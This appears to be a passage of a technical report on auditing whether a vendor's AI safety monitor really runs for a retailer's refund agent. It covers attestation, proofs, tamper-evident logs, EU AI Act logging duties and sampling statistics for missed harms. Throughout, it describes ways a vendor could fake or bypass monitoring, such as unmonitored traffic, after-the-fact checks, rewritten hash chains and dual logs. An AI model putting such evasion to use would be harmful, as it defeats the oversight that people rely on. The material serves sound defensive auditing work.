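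*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that one established system needs 803 seconds on a data-centre GPU to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion weights. A monitor of that size could score a conversation in one pass. Proving all one million checks would take about 223,000 GPU hours a month, or roughly 300 GPUs running day and night. Proving the checks on 1,000 randomly chosen conversations would take 223 GPU hours, which is practical.

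Proofs are becoming faster to produce. In August 2026 the startup Attestable reported proofs at 53 tokens per second for a model with 31 billion weights, on one GPU. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* points out that the company had not named its proof system or released anything that would let others repeat the measurement. A relying party who wants a proof to avoid trusting a company would therefore have to trust Attestable about the speed. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, another 2026 proposal, describes a protocol that commits to a whole computation in 5.8 milliseconds and opens only a small part of it for checking. An older system took 388 seconds to prove the same model's work. The newer protocol gives up some secrecy, because each proof includes a few of the weights.

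Song also saves effort by proving only a random selection of the calculations, and it keeps the weights hidden. But at the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation for every reply and still pass. The first version also doesn't cover separate classifiers, which would need their own commitment, so the retailer learns nothing about the monitor from proof that the agent's model is genuine.

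**Re-running a random sample.** An auditor with a copy of the monitor could run it again on a random sample of past conversations and compare the results with the vendor's records. The results may not match exactly, because tiny rounding differences depend on the hardware and on how many requests a server is handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a model with no deliberate randomness gave 80 different answers to the same prompt in 1,000 runs. In the paper's own method, the provider and the checker share a seed, the number from which a computer derives its random choices. More than 98% of the tokens then match, and 300 tokens are enough to detect a heavily compressed model almost without error.

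A monitor that gives a score is easier to check by re-running than an agent that writes text, because the auditor compares one number per conversation and can allow for rounding. If the vendor skipped the monitor in 1% of conversations, a random sample of *n* conversations includes at least one skipped conversation with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which reaches 95% at about *n* = 300. The auditor detects the skip only if the recorded result differs from the re-run result. If the records contain only "flagged" or "harmless", a vendor that wrote "harmless" without checking would agree with the monitor about 98% of the time, and a sample of 300 would expose it with a probability of only 6%. The records should therefore contain exact scores, such as 0.0312, which the vendor cannot guess.

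To re-run the monitor, the auditor also needs the real conversations, including customers' personal details. And a re-run cannot show when the original check took place. A vendor could run the monitor overnight, hours after customers had read the replies, then log genuine scores and pass the audit. Song's proofs have the same weakness, because they show that the provider holds a valid record of the computation, which it could have produced afterwards.

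**Inspecting the configuration.** An auditor can look at the vendor's live system and confirm that replies pass through version 4.2 at a threshold of 0.7. This takes a few days and no special technology, but the vendor could change the threshold the next morning. Jin and colleagues reject outside auditors for agents that strangers use across many platforms, because no single auditor would have everyone's trust. The retailer's task is easier because it has one vendor and one insurer, and the three can agree on an auditor.

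| Method | Main cost | What can stay secret | Whom the relying party must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation of every reply | Slower replies and larger servers | The agent, but not the monitor | The hardware maker and whoever hosts the machine |
| Attestable audit | A protected test of each version, then protected use | The model or monitor, and the test questions | The same companies, and the auditor who chose the test |
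| Zero-knowledge proof | Up to 15 minutes of GPU time per check | The model or monitor | The proof system and its software |
| Re-running a sample | About 300 checks a month | Nothing from the auditor | The auditor, and whoever supplies the conversations |
| Inspecting the configuration | A few days of an auditor's time | Nothing from the auditor | The auditor, and the vendor once the auditor leaves |

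For the retailer, an inspection after each change and a monthly re-run of 300 conversations would probably be enough to show that the monitor runs. Attestation is worth the extra cost if the vendor promises to block replies. The attested program releases a reply only after the monitor has checked it, so the attestation also shows that each check happened before the reply went out.

### Who vouches for the hardware

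Every attestation ultimately depends on a company's signature. In the experiments by Jin and colleagues, that company was AWS, which also owned the machines. This arrangement is common, and *AMD SEV-SNP* describes how it requires a customer to trust the cloud company to guard the hardware while assuming that the same company might interfere through software. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), makers of enclaves gave up resistance to physical attack to keep them fast. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' hardware so that each relying party can choose which maker to trust, but a flaw in any one maker's hardware could then leak the vendor's model.

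Physical attacks became a practical concern in 2025, when researchers disclosed several that work on current enclaves. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) explains that on some processors an attacker with physical access can extract the signing key and forge attestations. A full remedy requires hardware changes, which Sakurai does not expect soon. Until then, a verifier needs to know who controls the machine. Sakurai proposes that the organisation managing a set of machines issue a certificate for each processor's unique number. A verifier can check the certificate in a few milliseconds. Intel and AMD have comparable schemes for their own chips.

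The certificate helps if the vendor rents its machines from a large cloud company with guarded buildings. If the vendor owns the servers, the certificate proves only that they belong to the party with a motive to tamper. An insurer that relies on attestation should therefore require an independent host. The same caution applies to much of the technology for overseeing AI systems in use. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated twenty such mechanisms and found that fifteen already have commercial technology behind them, but are ready only if the company deploying the AI cooperates.

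### Monitors that the vendor keeps secret

Many vendors will not publish their monitor, either because it is their product or because attackers would study it. The hardware can still measure a secret program, but the buyer has no published code to check the measurement against, and learns only that the same unknown program ran each time.

An auditor can read the source code under a confidentiality agreement, build the program and publish its hash. The retailer can then compare that hash with the measurement in each attestation. Alternatively, an attestable audit can tie the hash to a test score, so that nobody outside the vendor reads the code. The retailer would then know how well the monitor performed on the auditor's test, but not how it works. Either way, each update changes the hash and requires a new review or test. A vendor that updates its monitor weekly will find this burdensome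 and may ask to make small changes without a new review or test. The retailer should refuse, because even a small change, such as a different threshold, can affect what the monitor flags.

### Traffic that goes around the enclave

Each attestation covers only one reply. In the Telegram demonstration by Jin and colleagues, users receive the signed attestation only if they ask for it. A vendor that worked this way could run a monitored copy of the agent for customers who want proof and an unmonitored copy for everyone else. Even if every monitored reply came with an attestation, the retailer would have to notice any replies that arrived without one.

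The retailer can check attestations automatically, since each check takes about 5 milliseconds. Its chat platform could block any reply that lacks a valid attestation, and its payment system could block any refund instruction that lacks one. The retailer controls both systems, so the vendor could not switch the checks off. Both checks should fail closed, blocking the reply or refund whenever verification fails. One route of the service that Bednar examined failed open. It recorded the result of a verification step but did not block requests when the step failed.

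## Checking that the logs are complete and unaltered

An attestation covers a single reply. To judge three months of monitoring, an auditor needs the vendor's log, the running record of what the agent and the monitor did. The vendor writes and stores this log and can usually edit it. In *NovaFabric*, Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) reviewed the documentation of eleven popular tools for recording AI agents' behaviour and found none with cryptographic protection against later changes to a stored record. Seyedkazemi Ardebili is developing an alternative to these tools and so has a stake in the finding, but a buyer can easily check a particular vendor's log by asking the vendor how anyone would notice an edit.

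### What each entry should contain

Suppose a customer complains in June that the agent promised her a $400 refund in April, against the retailer's policy. To find out what the monitor did, an outsider needs an entry like this:

| Field | Example | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Check finished at 09:14:05, reply sent at 09:14:06 | Whether the check came first |
| Input | The customer's message and the documents the agent retrieved | Whether somebody tricked the agent |
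| Output | The agent's draft and the reply the customer saw | Whether the monitor changed anything |
| Tool calls | An order lookup | Whether any money moved |
| Versions | Agent model, instructions, refund policy 12, monitor 4.2 | Whether the vendor's claim covers this conversation |
| Threshold | 0.7 | How high a score had to be to trigger a block |
| Score | 0.6412 | How close the monitor came to blocking the reply |
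| Action taken | Sent | Whether the system obeyed the monitor |
| Human decision | None | Who approved the reply, if anyone |

Here the monitor missed the reply because it scored just below the threshold. Without the score and the threshold, the outsider could not tell whether the monitor missed the reply or flagged it but failed to stop it. The log needs an entry for every conversation, including those the monitor did not flag, because the misses are among them.

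*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes a similar record for agents that carry out long tasks. The record separates the action the model proposed from the command that ran, since a monitor or a person may intervene in between. It also includes which sources the agent had read and, where applicable, which agent delegated the task. It leaves out the model's written reasoning, partly because model providers may forbid customers to log it. If the monitor reads that reasoning, an auditor cannot see what the monitor was judging.

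A supervisor's name in the log doesn't prove that the supervisor approved an action, because anyone who can write to the log can type it in. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore want the approver to sign the specific action digitally, and they would also record what the approver saw on the screen. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that many failures arise from confusion over roles and oversight, so logs should show when a person was supposed to check the system and who made the final decision. Seyedkazemi Ardebili describes another proposal, *Audit Trails for Accountability*, which keeps a dated ledger of who was responsible for each event in a model's life. For the retailer, the most useful of these entries would show who changed the monitor's threshold and when.

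Separate fields also make a log easier to search. In one planted incident, Bindschaedler and colleagues searched an ordinary text log for the relevant rule check and got 79 matches, of which one was correct. A search by field returned only the correct one.

### How a hash chain exposes an edit

A tamper-evident log is a record built so that others can detect later changes or deletions. The simplest kind relies on hashes, the same fingerprints that attestation uses. Each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so the hash *hᵢ* of entry *i* depends on everything up to that point:

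*hᵢ* = Hash(*contentᵢ*, *hᵢ₋₁*)

Three entries might look like this, with invented hashes of four characters instead of the usual 64:

| Entry | Content | Hash of the previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Score 0.02, sent | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Score 0.82, sent | 7c1e | b940 |
| 3 | Score 0.05, sent | b940 | 2fd6 |

The second entry is awkward for the vendor because the reply was sent even though the score was above the threshold of 0.7. If an employee changes "sent" to "blocked", the hash of entry 2 changes from b940 to, say, e35a. Entry 3 still contains b940, so an auditor who recomputes the hashes finds a mismatch. Deleting entry 2 also breaks the chain, because entry 3 would then follow entry 1, whose hash is 7c1e instead of b940.

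But the employee can repair the chain by putting e35a into entry 3, computing a new hash for that entry, and updating every later entry in the same way. Bindschaedler and colleagues' prototype took about 48 microseconds to write an entry. At that speed, rewriting a million entries would take less than a minute. A hash chain that never leaves the vendor's computers therefore offers little protection against the vendor.

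The chain can miss even a clumsy edit to the last entry, because no later entry contains that entry's hash. When Bindschaedler and colleagues edited or deleted entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000 entries, the chain alone exposed nine of the ten changes and missed only the one to the final entry.

### Merkle trees and outside copies of the hash

The vendor can no longer change earlier log entries unnoticed once someone else has a copy of the latest hash. Suppose it emails the hash to the retailer and the insurer every evening, and on 14 April the hash is 2fd6. If the vendor changes that day's entries a week later, the recomputed hash for 14 April will not match the 2fd6 they received. The email costs almost nothing and reveals nothing about the conversations.

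This also prevents the vendor from keeping two logs, one for the retailer and a more flattering one for the insurer. Since each log could be an intact chain, checking one alone may not reveal the other. In the same experiments, checks on a single log never detected the second log, while comparison with a published hash always did. The retailer and the insurer should therefore get the hash from the same place or compare their copies.

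With a chain alone, an auditor who wants to verify one conversation has to recompute every hash from there to the next published one. A Merkle tree makes this much quicker. The vendor's software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, until a single hash remains, called the root. For four entries:

root = Hash(Hash(*h*₁, *h*₂), Hash(*h*₃, *h*₄))

The vendor proves that entry 3 is in the log by giving the auditor the entry, *h*₄, and Hash(*h*₁, *h*₂). The auditor hashes the entry, hashes the result together with *h*₄, hashes that together with Hash(*h*₁, *h*₂), and checks that the final hash matches the published root. Doubling the size of the log adds one hash to the proof. For a million entries, the proof is 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, and the auditor does not need to see any of the other 999,999 conversations.

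Agent Flight Recorder builds a tree for every 100 entries and links each tree's root to the one before, so nobody can remove a whole batch unnoticed. With the trees added, the system detected every edit, deletion and change of order in the tests, including changes to the final entry. The tests used artificial logs and did not compare the design with other protected logging systems.

The full version publishes the linked roots on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company controls. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate the cost per 100,000 entries at $2.30 on a secondary network and $6,885 on the main Ethereum network. At one entry per conversation, the retailer's traffic would cost about $23 a month on the secondary network or $69,000 on Ethereum. They think a blockchain is worth using when the parties have not agreed on a neutral intermediary. Otherwise a timestamping authority,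 which signs a hash together with the date, may be cheaper and simpler. The retailer, vendor and insurer can name one in their contract, so they don't need a blockchain.

They should also agree on how often the vendor publishes a hash, because the vendor can change entries until it publishes their hash. With a nightly hash, the vendor could change a 09:14 entry from "sent" to "blocked" that afternoon. If it publishes after every 100 conversations, it has about four minutes on average to make such a change. The vendor could gain time by publishing late, so the contract should treat a late hash as a failure that the vendor has to explain.

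### False and missing entries

These methods protect an entry only after someone has written it. If the vendor's software records "blocked" for a reply that the customer received, the chain preserves the false entry. It would also preserve a false first entry, such as one stating that monitor version 4.2 is running at a threshold of 0.7. NovaFabric adds a digital signature and a trusted timestamp to the record of each agent session, but Seyedkazemi Ardebili warns that whoever holds the signing key can sign a false record, and that no later check will detect it.

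An unbroken chain doesn't prove that the log is complete either. If a conversation bypasses the recording software, the next entry links to the previous one and the chain shows no gap. Numbering the entries doesn't help, because the software numbers only the events that reach it. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not one of their goals. They suggest running the component that handles tool calls in protected hardware, so that outsiders could confirm that the vendor had not disabled the recording, but they have not built this.

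An honest vendor's log may have gaps too. In tests, NovaFabric recorded every expected model call and every expected tool call made through MCP, a common protocol for connecting agents to other software. But its records were only 65% complete when measured against all the evidence that ten test scenarios were supposed to produce, because the software does not yet capture some kinds of event. Buyers should ask which kinds of event their vendor's recorder leaves out.

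### Comparing the log with records the vendor does not control

To find missing entries, an auditor can compare the log with records that other people keep. For April, the retailer might have these:

| Record | Who keeps it | Count | What the auditor should find in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations on the chat platform | The retailer | 1,000,000 | An entry for each conversation |
| Refunds that the agent issued | The payment company | 30,000 | A tool call for each refund |
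| Requests to the monitor's model | The model provider | 1,020,000 | No more checks than the provider counted |
| Complaints about the agent | The retailer's help desk | 2,000 | An entry for each conversation that led to a complaint |

When harmful events occur in only 0.1% of conversations, a log can be 99.9% complete and still omit all of them. Suppose the log covers only 988,000 of the month's 1,000,000 conversations. The retailer traces 10,500 of the missing 12,000 to customers who left before the agent replied, which leaves 1,500 unexplained. Those are only 0.15% of the traffic, but they could include all 1,000 of the month's conversations that contain an improper refund promise.

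The retailer's chat platform should give each conversation a random identifier before passing it to the vendor, and the auditor should check that the platform's list of identifiers matches the vendor's. Comparing only the totals would miss a vendor that deleted 1,000 awkward conversations and invented 1,000 harmless ones. A computer can compare the lists in seconds, without anyone reading the conversations.

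If the monitor is a language model that the vendor rents, the model provider's usage data can reveal unchecked conversations. For example, if the provider counted 600,000 requests and each request checks one conversation, at least 400,000 of the million conversations went unchecked. The 1,020,000 requests in the table don't prove that the monitor checked every conversation, because they include second attempts after errors and perhaps the vendor's own tests. The auditor should get the figures from the provider or watch the vendor download them, since a vendor can edit a spreadsheet. If the vendor runs the monitor on computers rented from a cloud company, the bill shows that the machines ran but not what they did. If the vendor owns the computers, or also makes the model, there may be no independent usage record.

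Complaints are useful for checking the log because they tend to come from conversations that went wrong, which a dishonest vendor has most reason to delete. Suppose the vendor deletes, at random, a tenth of the conversations in which the monitor missed an improper promise, and customers have complained about 32 such conversations. The probability that at least one of the 32 is missing from the log is 1 − 0.9³², or about 97%. The vendor could avoid detection by waiting to see who complains and deleting only the other conversations, but not if it must publish a hash of the log before most complaints arrive.

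If the retailer's platform already rejects replies without a valid hardware attestation, it can keep the attestation for every reply it lets through. This gives it an even better list to compare with the log.

### The AI Act's logging duties and their new dates

The EU's AI Act requires logs only for systems it classifies as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, such a system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its sale, and let the organisation using it watch how it operates. Article 12 lists specific data to record only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distance. This data includes the start and end of each use and who verified the result.

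Article 19, reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 19*, requires the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) to keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law says otherwise. *Record-Keeping*, a draft compliance guide from the company BAUER GROUP, notes that Article 26 sets the same minimum for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The German data protection blog datenschutz notizen adds that providers must explain to deployers how to collect, store and interpret the logs, and must give the authorities access on request.

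None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July, postponed them without changing the wording of the three articles. The new dates are:

- 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act. The previous date was 2 August 2026. The National Law Review gives employment, education and credit assessment as examples.
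- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A refund agent is unlikely to count as high-risk, so the retailer will probably have to get its logging rights from the contract.

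### Two draft standards

Two technical standards are meant to fill in the detail, and ISO/IEC 24970 is the international one. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that it had reached the final-draft stage. On its project page *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards institute DIN already calls it ISO/IEC 24970:2026 but still lists the German version as a final draft. A contract that refers to the standard should therefore name the exact edition.

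The 2025 draft, published in Europe as CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), sorts the events that should trigger a log entry into ordinary operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. Examples include a user's request, a suspected attack and a gradual change in the model's behaviour. According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, the entries must mainly describe errors, including their severity and how the system recovered, along with context such as times and component identifiers. The draft does not require a fixed format. A monitor that misses an improper promise produces no error message, so the retailer should insist that entries also include the score and the threshold. The draft's introduction states that developers "cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running."

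The European standard, EN 18229-1, is at an earlier stage. The May 2026 draft, *AI trustworthiness framework*, is out for comment, and CEN, the European standards committee, plans to publish the final version on 30 May 2027, about six months before the first deadline. If the EU then lists the standard in its Official Journal, regulators will presume that a system built to it meets the corresponding requirements of the Act.

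The draft defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how the system was functioning, in enough detail to verify that it matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The draft also counts the absence of an expected change as an event, so a buyer could argue that a skipped check belongs in the log.

Under the draft European standard, the vendor decides how much traceability suits the system's purpose, then assesses possible hazards to see which extra requirements apply. If a hazard could cause irreversible harm, for example, the vendor must keep the logs long enough for someone to identify and trace the harm. But the draft defines harm as damage to health or interference with fundamental rights, and a wrongly promised refund is probably neither. A vendor could therefore follow the standard and still record very little about the failures that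 cost this retailer money.

| Source | What it requires | What it leaves to the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months | The exact events, and whether to use hash chains |
| ISO/IEC 24970, 2025 draft | Defined triggers, error details, secure storage | The format and the design of the recorder |
| EN 18229-1, 2026 draft | Logs that allow a reconstruction, with extra duties for some hazards | The level of traceability |

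The six-month minimum is too short for the retailer. Its claim covers 1 March to 31 May 2027, so a vendor that kept logs for exactly six months could delete the first day's entries on 1 September, perhaps before the reviewers had finished. The contract should require the vendor to keep all the logs until the auditor has reported and the time for disputes has passed. It should also give the auditor and the insurer access to the logs, since the duty to give the authorities access doesn't cover them.

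### Giving an auditor limited access

A log detailed enough for an auditor is also sensitive, because it contains customers' addresses and complaints, and its scores could help an attacker learn what the monitor misses. Customers may also have a legal right to have their data deleted, but deleting an entry breaks the chain.

Bindschaedler and colleagues deal with this by storing the conversations outside the chain, in encrypted form. The chain holds only a short record of each event with a hash of its contents, so the vendor can delete a conversation without damaging the chain. The vendor can also destroy the key that unlocks the conversation, but the software derives each entry's key from a key for the whole batch, so anyone with the batch key can recreate the destroyed one. The vendor therefore has to replace the batch key and protect the remaining entries again. Bindschaedler and colleagues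 do not promise that this satisfies European privacy law. Whether it does may depend on what the remaining record reveals.

Separate keys also allow a limited audit. If the auditor asks for 300 conversations, the vendor releases 300 keys, which open only those conversations. The auditor then checks that each decrypted conversation matches its hash and belongs to the published root. This works only if the vendor cooperates, since the auditor cannot use a published hash to recover conversations that the vendor has lost or refuses to unlock.

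The retailer's own chat platform has the conversations, so the vendor may not need to reveal any. The auditor can take the text from the retailer and the score, threshold and text hash from the vendor. If the hash of the retailer's text matches the vendor's, both records concern the same conversation, and the vendor has not substituted an easier one. Both companies must format the text identically, because a single extra space would change the hash.

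Another option is to remove sensitive details before sharing the log. NovaFabric does this for passwords and other credentials, and attaches a signed statement that it has removed them. In tests, it removed all 14 types of planted credential and left nine harmless lookalikes in place. Before that, Seyedkazemi Ardebili had to repair the removal rules, and withdrew an earlier measurement because the test data were faulty. Customers' personal details are harder to remove because they follow less regular patterns. A reviewer may also need some of them, such as the amount of a refund, to judge whether the agent broke the policy.

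If the monitor's instructions are a trade secret, the log can contain a hash of them instead of the text, and the auditor can read the text in confidence. According to VDE's summary, the ISO draft allows outsiders access to the logs only if they have permission and can guarantee to store the logs securely and delete them when they no longer need them.

Whichever method the auditor uses, they should choose the conversations at random, and only after the vendor has published the hashes for the whole period. A vendor that knew the selection earlier could fix those entries before publishing their hashes and leave the rest as they were. If the vendor cannot produce a chosen conversation by an agreed deadline, the auditor should count that as a failure, because replacing the conversation with another would reward the vendor for losing it.

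## Measuring what the monitor misses

With a complete log, an auditor can see which conversations the monitor flagged and which it let through. To learn how many harmful ones it let through, somebody has to read conversations it didn't flag.

### Why checking the flags is not enough

Suppose that in April the monitor flags 3,000 of the retailer's one million conversations. Reviewers read all 3,000 and find an improper refund promise in 1,200 of them. The other 1,800 are false alarms, about 0.2% of the harmless conversations. The vendor can truthfully report that 40% of its flags are correct, but reviewers can't calculate the detection rate from the flagged conversations alone, because it also depends on how many improper promises the monitor missed. Those are all in the 997,000 conversations that nobody has read. The monitor catches 95% of improper promises if it missed 63, but only half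 if it missed 1,200.

Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. Doctors seldom order a biopsy for a patient whose scan looks normal, so they seldom discover the cancers that the scan missed. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives a hypothetical example with 500 patients. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy and 5 of those have cancer. Among the biopsied patients, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But if cancer is equally common in the patients who had no biopsy, there are about 67 cancers among the 100 abnormal scans and 50 among the 400 normal ones, and the scan detected only about 57% of them.

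The gap can be just as wide in a system that millions of people use. The social network Bluesky publishes its moderation decisions, so Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) could check them from outside in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*. They read 1,000 posts that the service had labelled and judged 83.7% harmful. They also read 1,000 posts drawn at random from everything published in 2025 and judged 27 harmful. The service had labelled only 6 of those 27, a detection rate of 22%. With so few harmful posts, the true rate could be from about 9% to 42%, but even 42% is far below what a buyer might infer from the 83.7% figure. In the categories that Bluesky labels automatically, mainly sexual and graphic images, the service caught 6 of 10 harmful posts. It caught none of the other 17, which belonged to categories that moderators label by hand, and moderators usually see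 only what somebody has reported.

### Sampling the unflagged traffic

Harmful conversations make up 40% of the flagged traffic but a tiny share of the rest, so it makes sense to read all the flagged traffic and a random sample of the rest, then add the results. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of how often police crash reports document pregnancy and harm to a fetus, uses this design. It selects a fraction of a percent of the reports with a word filter and examines them in full, then asks a single question about each report in a random tenth of the remainder.

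Suppose the retailer's reviewers draw 10,000 of the 997,000 unflagged conversations and find 2 improper promises. If the rest of the unflagged traffic is similar, the monitor missed about 200:

997,000 × 2/10,000 ≈ 200

1,200 ÷ (1,200 + 200) ≈ 86%

The base rate, which is how often harmful events occur in ordinary use before the monitor acts, is then about 1,400 per million conversations, or 0.14%.

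Another random 10,000 might easily have contained no improper promises, or five. To find a 95% interval for the total number missed, the auditor works out how high or low that total could be before a count of 2 would be surprising. If the unflagged traffic contained 720 improper promises, a sample of 10,000 would include 7.2 on average, and the chance of finding 2 or fewer would be only 2.5%. If it contained 24, the sample would include 0.24 on average, and the chance of finding 2 or more would also be 2.5%. The interval is therefore 24 to 720 misses, which corresponds to a detection rate between 62% and 98%. The vendor's claimed rate of 95% is inside that range, so the reviewers have neither confirmed nor refuted it.

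This range covers only random sampling error. It treats the 1,200 as exact, assuming the reviewers read every flag and judged each one correctly.

A single conversation changes the estimate a lot. With one improper promise in the sample instead of two, the estimate would be 92%, and with three it would be 80%. Cronin and Vickers found published results that were just as sensitive to a single case. One study reported a corrected detection rate of 100% for a test for the virus that causes cervical cancer, but one more missed case would have cut that to 70%.

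Under the retailer's contract, the reviewers read a random sample of all conversations, flagged or not. A sample of 10,000 would contain about 14 improper promises, 12 of them flagged, and the interval for the share flagged would run from 57% to 98%. That is only slightly wider than the interval when reviewers read all 3,000 flagged conversations, because most of the uncertainty comes from the improper promises the monitor missed, and reading every flagged conversation doesn't reduce it.

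### The rule of three

If the reviewers had found no improper promises in the 10,000, the same arithmetic would give zero misses and a detection rate of 100%, which would not be credible. The clean sample would still put an upper limit on how common misses could be.

Let *r* be the share of unflagged conversations that are harmful. One conversation drawn at random is harmless with probability 1 − *r*, and *n* of them are all harmless with probability (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The limit is the value of *r* at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance:

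(1 − *r*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *r*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *r* is small, ln(1 − *r*) is about −*r*, so *r* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces bounds of this type to papers from 1934 and 1983.

For the retailer, 3/10,000 of 997,000 is about 300 possible misses. Even a sample with no misses would therefore support a detection rate of only 1,200 ÷ 1,500, or 80%.

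The 3 depends on the confidence level. *SignalCount* (2026), which describes software for estimating how many records match a description, derives the limit the same way but uses a 10% chance instead of 5%, which turns the 3 into 2.3. With 2.3, the same clean sample would support 84%. A vendor could improve its figure by choosing a lower confidence level, without improving its monitor, so the contract should fix the level in advance.

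The rule also works backwards. A monitor that catches 1,200 improper promises and has a detection rate of 95% misses 63. That is one in about 15,800 unflagged conversations, so the reviewers must read three times as many, about 47,000, and find no improper promise in any of them. In general, with *U* unflagged conversations, *H* harmful ones caught and a target detection rate *d*:

*n* ≈ 3 × *U* × *d* ÷ (*H* × (1 − *d*))

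Reading 47,000 conversations at two minutes each takes nearly 1,600 hours, most of a working year for one person. The reviewers don't need to repeat this every month. The claim covers March to May, and *U* and *H* both triple over three months, so 47,000 conversations are enough for the whole period, or about 16,000 a month. The result would be an average, which could hide one bad month.

A monitor that only just meets the claim will almost certainly fail such a test, because a sample of 47,000 would contain three of its misses on average. Even one that really catches 99% would fail 44% of the time. The parties can make the test fairer by allowing a few misses in a larger sample:

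| Misses allowed in the sample | Conversations to read | Chance that a monitor with a 99% detection rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47,000 | 56% |
| 1 | 75,000 | 77% |
| 2 | 99,000 | 88% |

Some harms are too rare for any practical test to measure. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a clean result, meaning no harmful answers, on 520 prompts, the size of the public test set AdvBench. A model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 has a 59% chance of a clean result, and a model with half that rate has a 77% chance, so the result hardly distinguishes them. More common harms are easier to test for, since a clean result on 299 prompts is enough to rule out a rate of one in 100 with 95% confidence. An insurer can therefore learn something from tests about improper refunds, but very little about a disaster that happens once in ten million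 conversations.

### Ways to read fewer conversations

Many missed promises probably scored just under the threshold, so reviewers will find more of them if they concentrate there. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind, which Pinterest has run daily for more than a year to estimate how often its users see forbidden content. The system is more likely to sample items with high risk scores or many views. It then weights each sampled item by the inverse of its chance of selection, so that sampling risky items more often does not inflate the estimate.

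The retailer could split its unflagged conversations into 20,000 that scored between 0.3 and 0.7 and 977,000 that scored lower. Suppose its reviewers read 4,000 from the first group and find 32 improper promises, then read 6,000 from the second and find none. Since they read one in five conversations from the first group, it contains about 160 misses, and this estimate is much more reliable than one based on two cases. But by the rule of three, the second group could contain nearly 490. The detection rate could therefore be as low as 65%, only slightly better than the 62% from the simple sample.

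The vendor can treat low-scoring conversations as almost certainly harmless only if the monitor's scores are right. Singh and colleagues looked for harmful images that Bluesky had missed by searching for unlabelled posts that resembled labelled ones. They ran these through a commercial classifier and public rules that closely reproduce Bluesky's own decisions. Of 36 harmful posts that Bluesky had missed, 22 scored below a threshold but close to it. The other 14 scored far below any threshold because the rules did not use the features that the classifier had detected. Dobi and colleagues give every item some chance of selection, however low its score, so that such cases can still be found. This makes the estimate less precise, since one improper promise in the retailer's low-scoring sample would count as 163 misses.

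The retailer could also run a second monitor on the same traffic. Suppose the second monitor flags 900 improper promises, and the first had flagged 800 of them, or 89%. If the two make mistakes independently, that is a fair estimate of the first monitor's overall detection rate. Biologists estimate animal populations similarly, from the number of marked animals that turn up in a second catch. Reviewers would need to read only the flags that the second monitor raised and the first did not.

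However, two monitors rarely make mistakes independently, since both may well miss a promise in unusual wording. If 300 improper promises escape both monitors, the true total is 1,600 and the first monitor's detection rate is 75%, but the retailer would still calculate 89%. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested seven monitors and found that 15 of the 21 pairs missed the same requests more often than chance would predict. *Estimates of sensitivity and specificity can be biased* lists the chance that both tests miss the same case as one cause of bias in two-test cancer screening. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, considered a similar calculation for content moderation, based on the overlap between audits and user appeals, but rejected it as too unstable to be useful.

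The estimate improves if the second monitor works differently from the first. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested a probe, a small program that reads the protected model's internal activity. The probe and a classifier made more independent errors than two classifiers did. That does not make their errors fully independent, so the retailer should treat the 89% as optimistic.

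A second monitor can still disprove a claim about how much the first one catches. The first monitor caught 1,200 improper promises, and the second found 100 that the first had missed. There were therefore at least 1,300, and the first caught at most 92% of them, whether or not the two monitors tend to miss the same cases.

Confirmed complaints set a ceiling on the detection rate in the same way, as Agarwal and colleagues show. If customers complain about 32 of April's conversations and a review confirms that the monitor missed an improper promise in each, the detection rate is at most 1,200 ÷ 1,232, or 97%. With 64 confirmed complaints, the 95% claim is false. The ceiling holds whoever complains and however many stay silent, because further confirmed complaints can only lower it. If as many as 10% of the confirmations might be wrong, the retailer needs 71 to show that the claim is false.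 A lack of complaints does not show that the detection rate is high. Agarwal and colleagues, who work at Meta, have not yet tried the method on real data.

### How reviewers' mistakes distort the estimate

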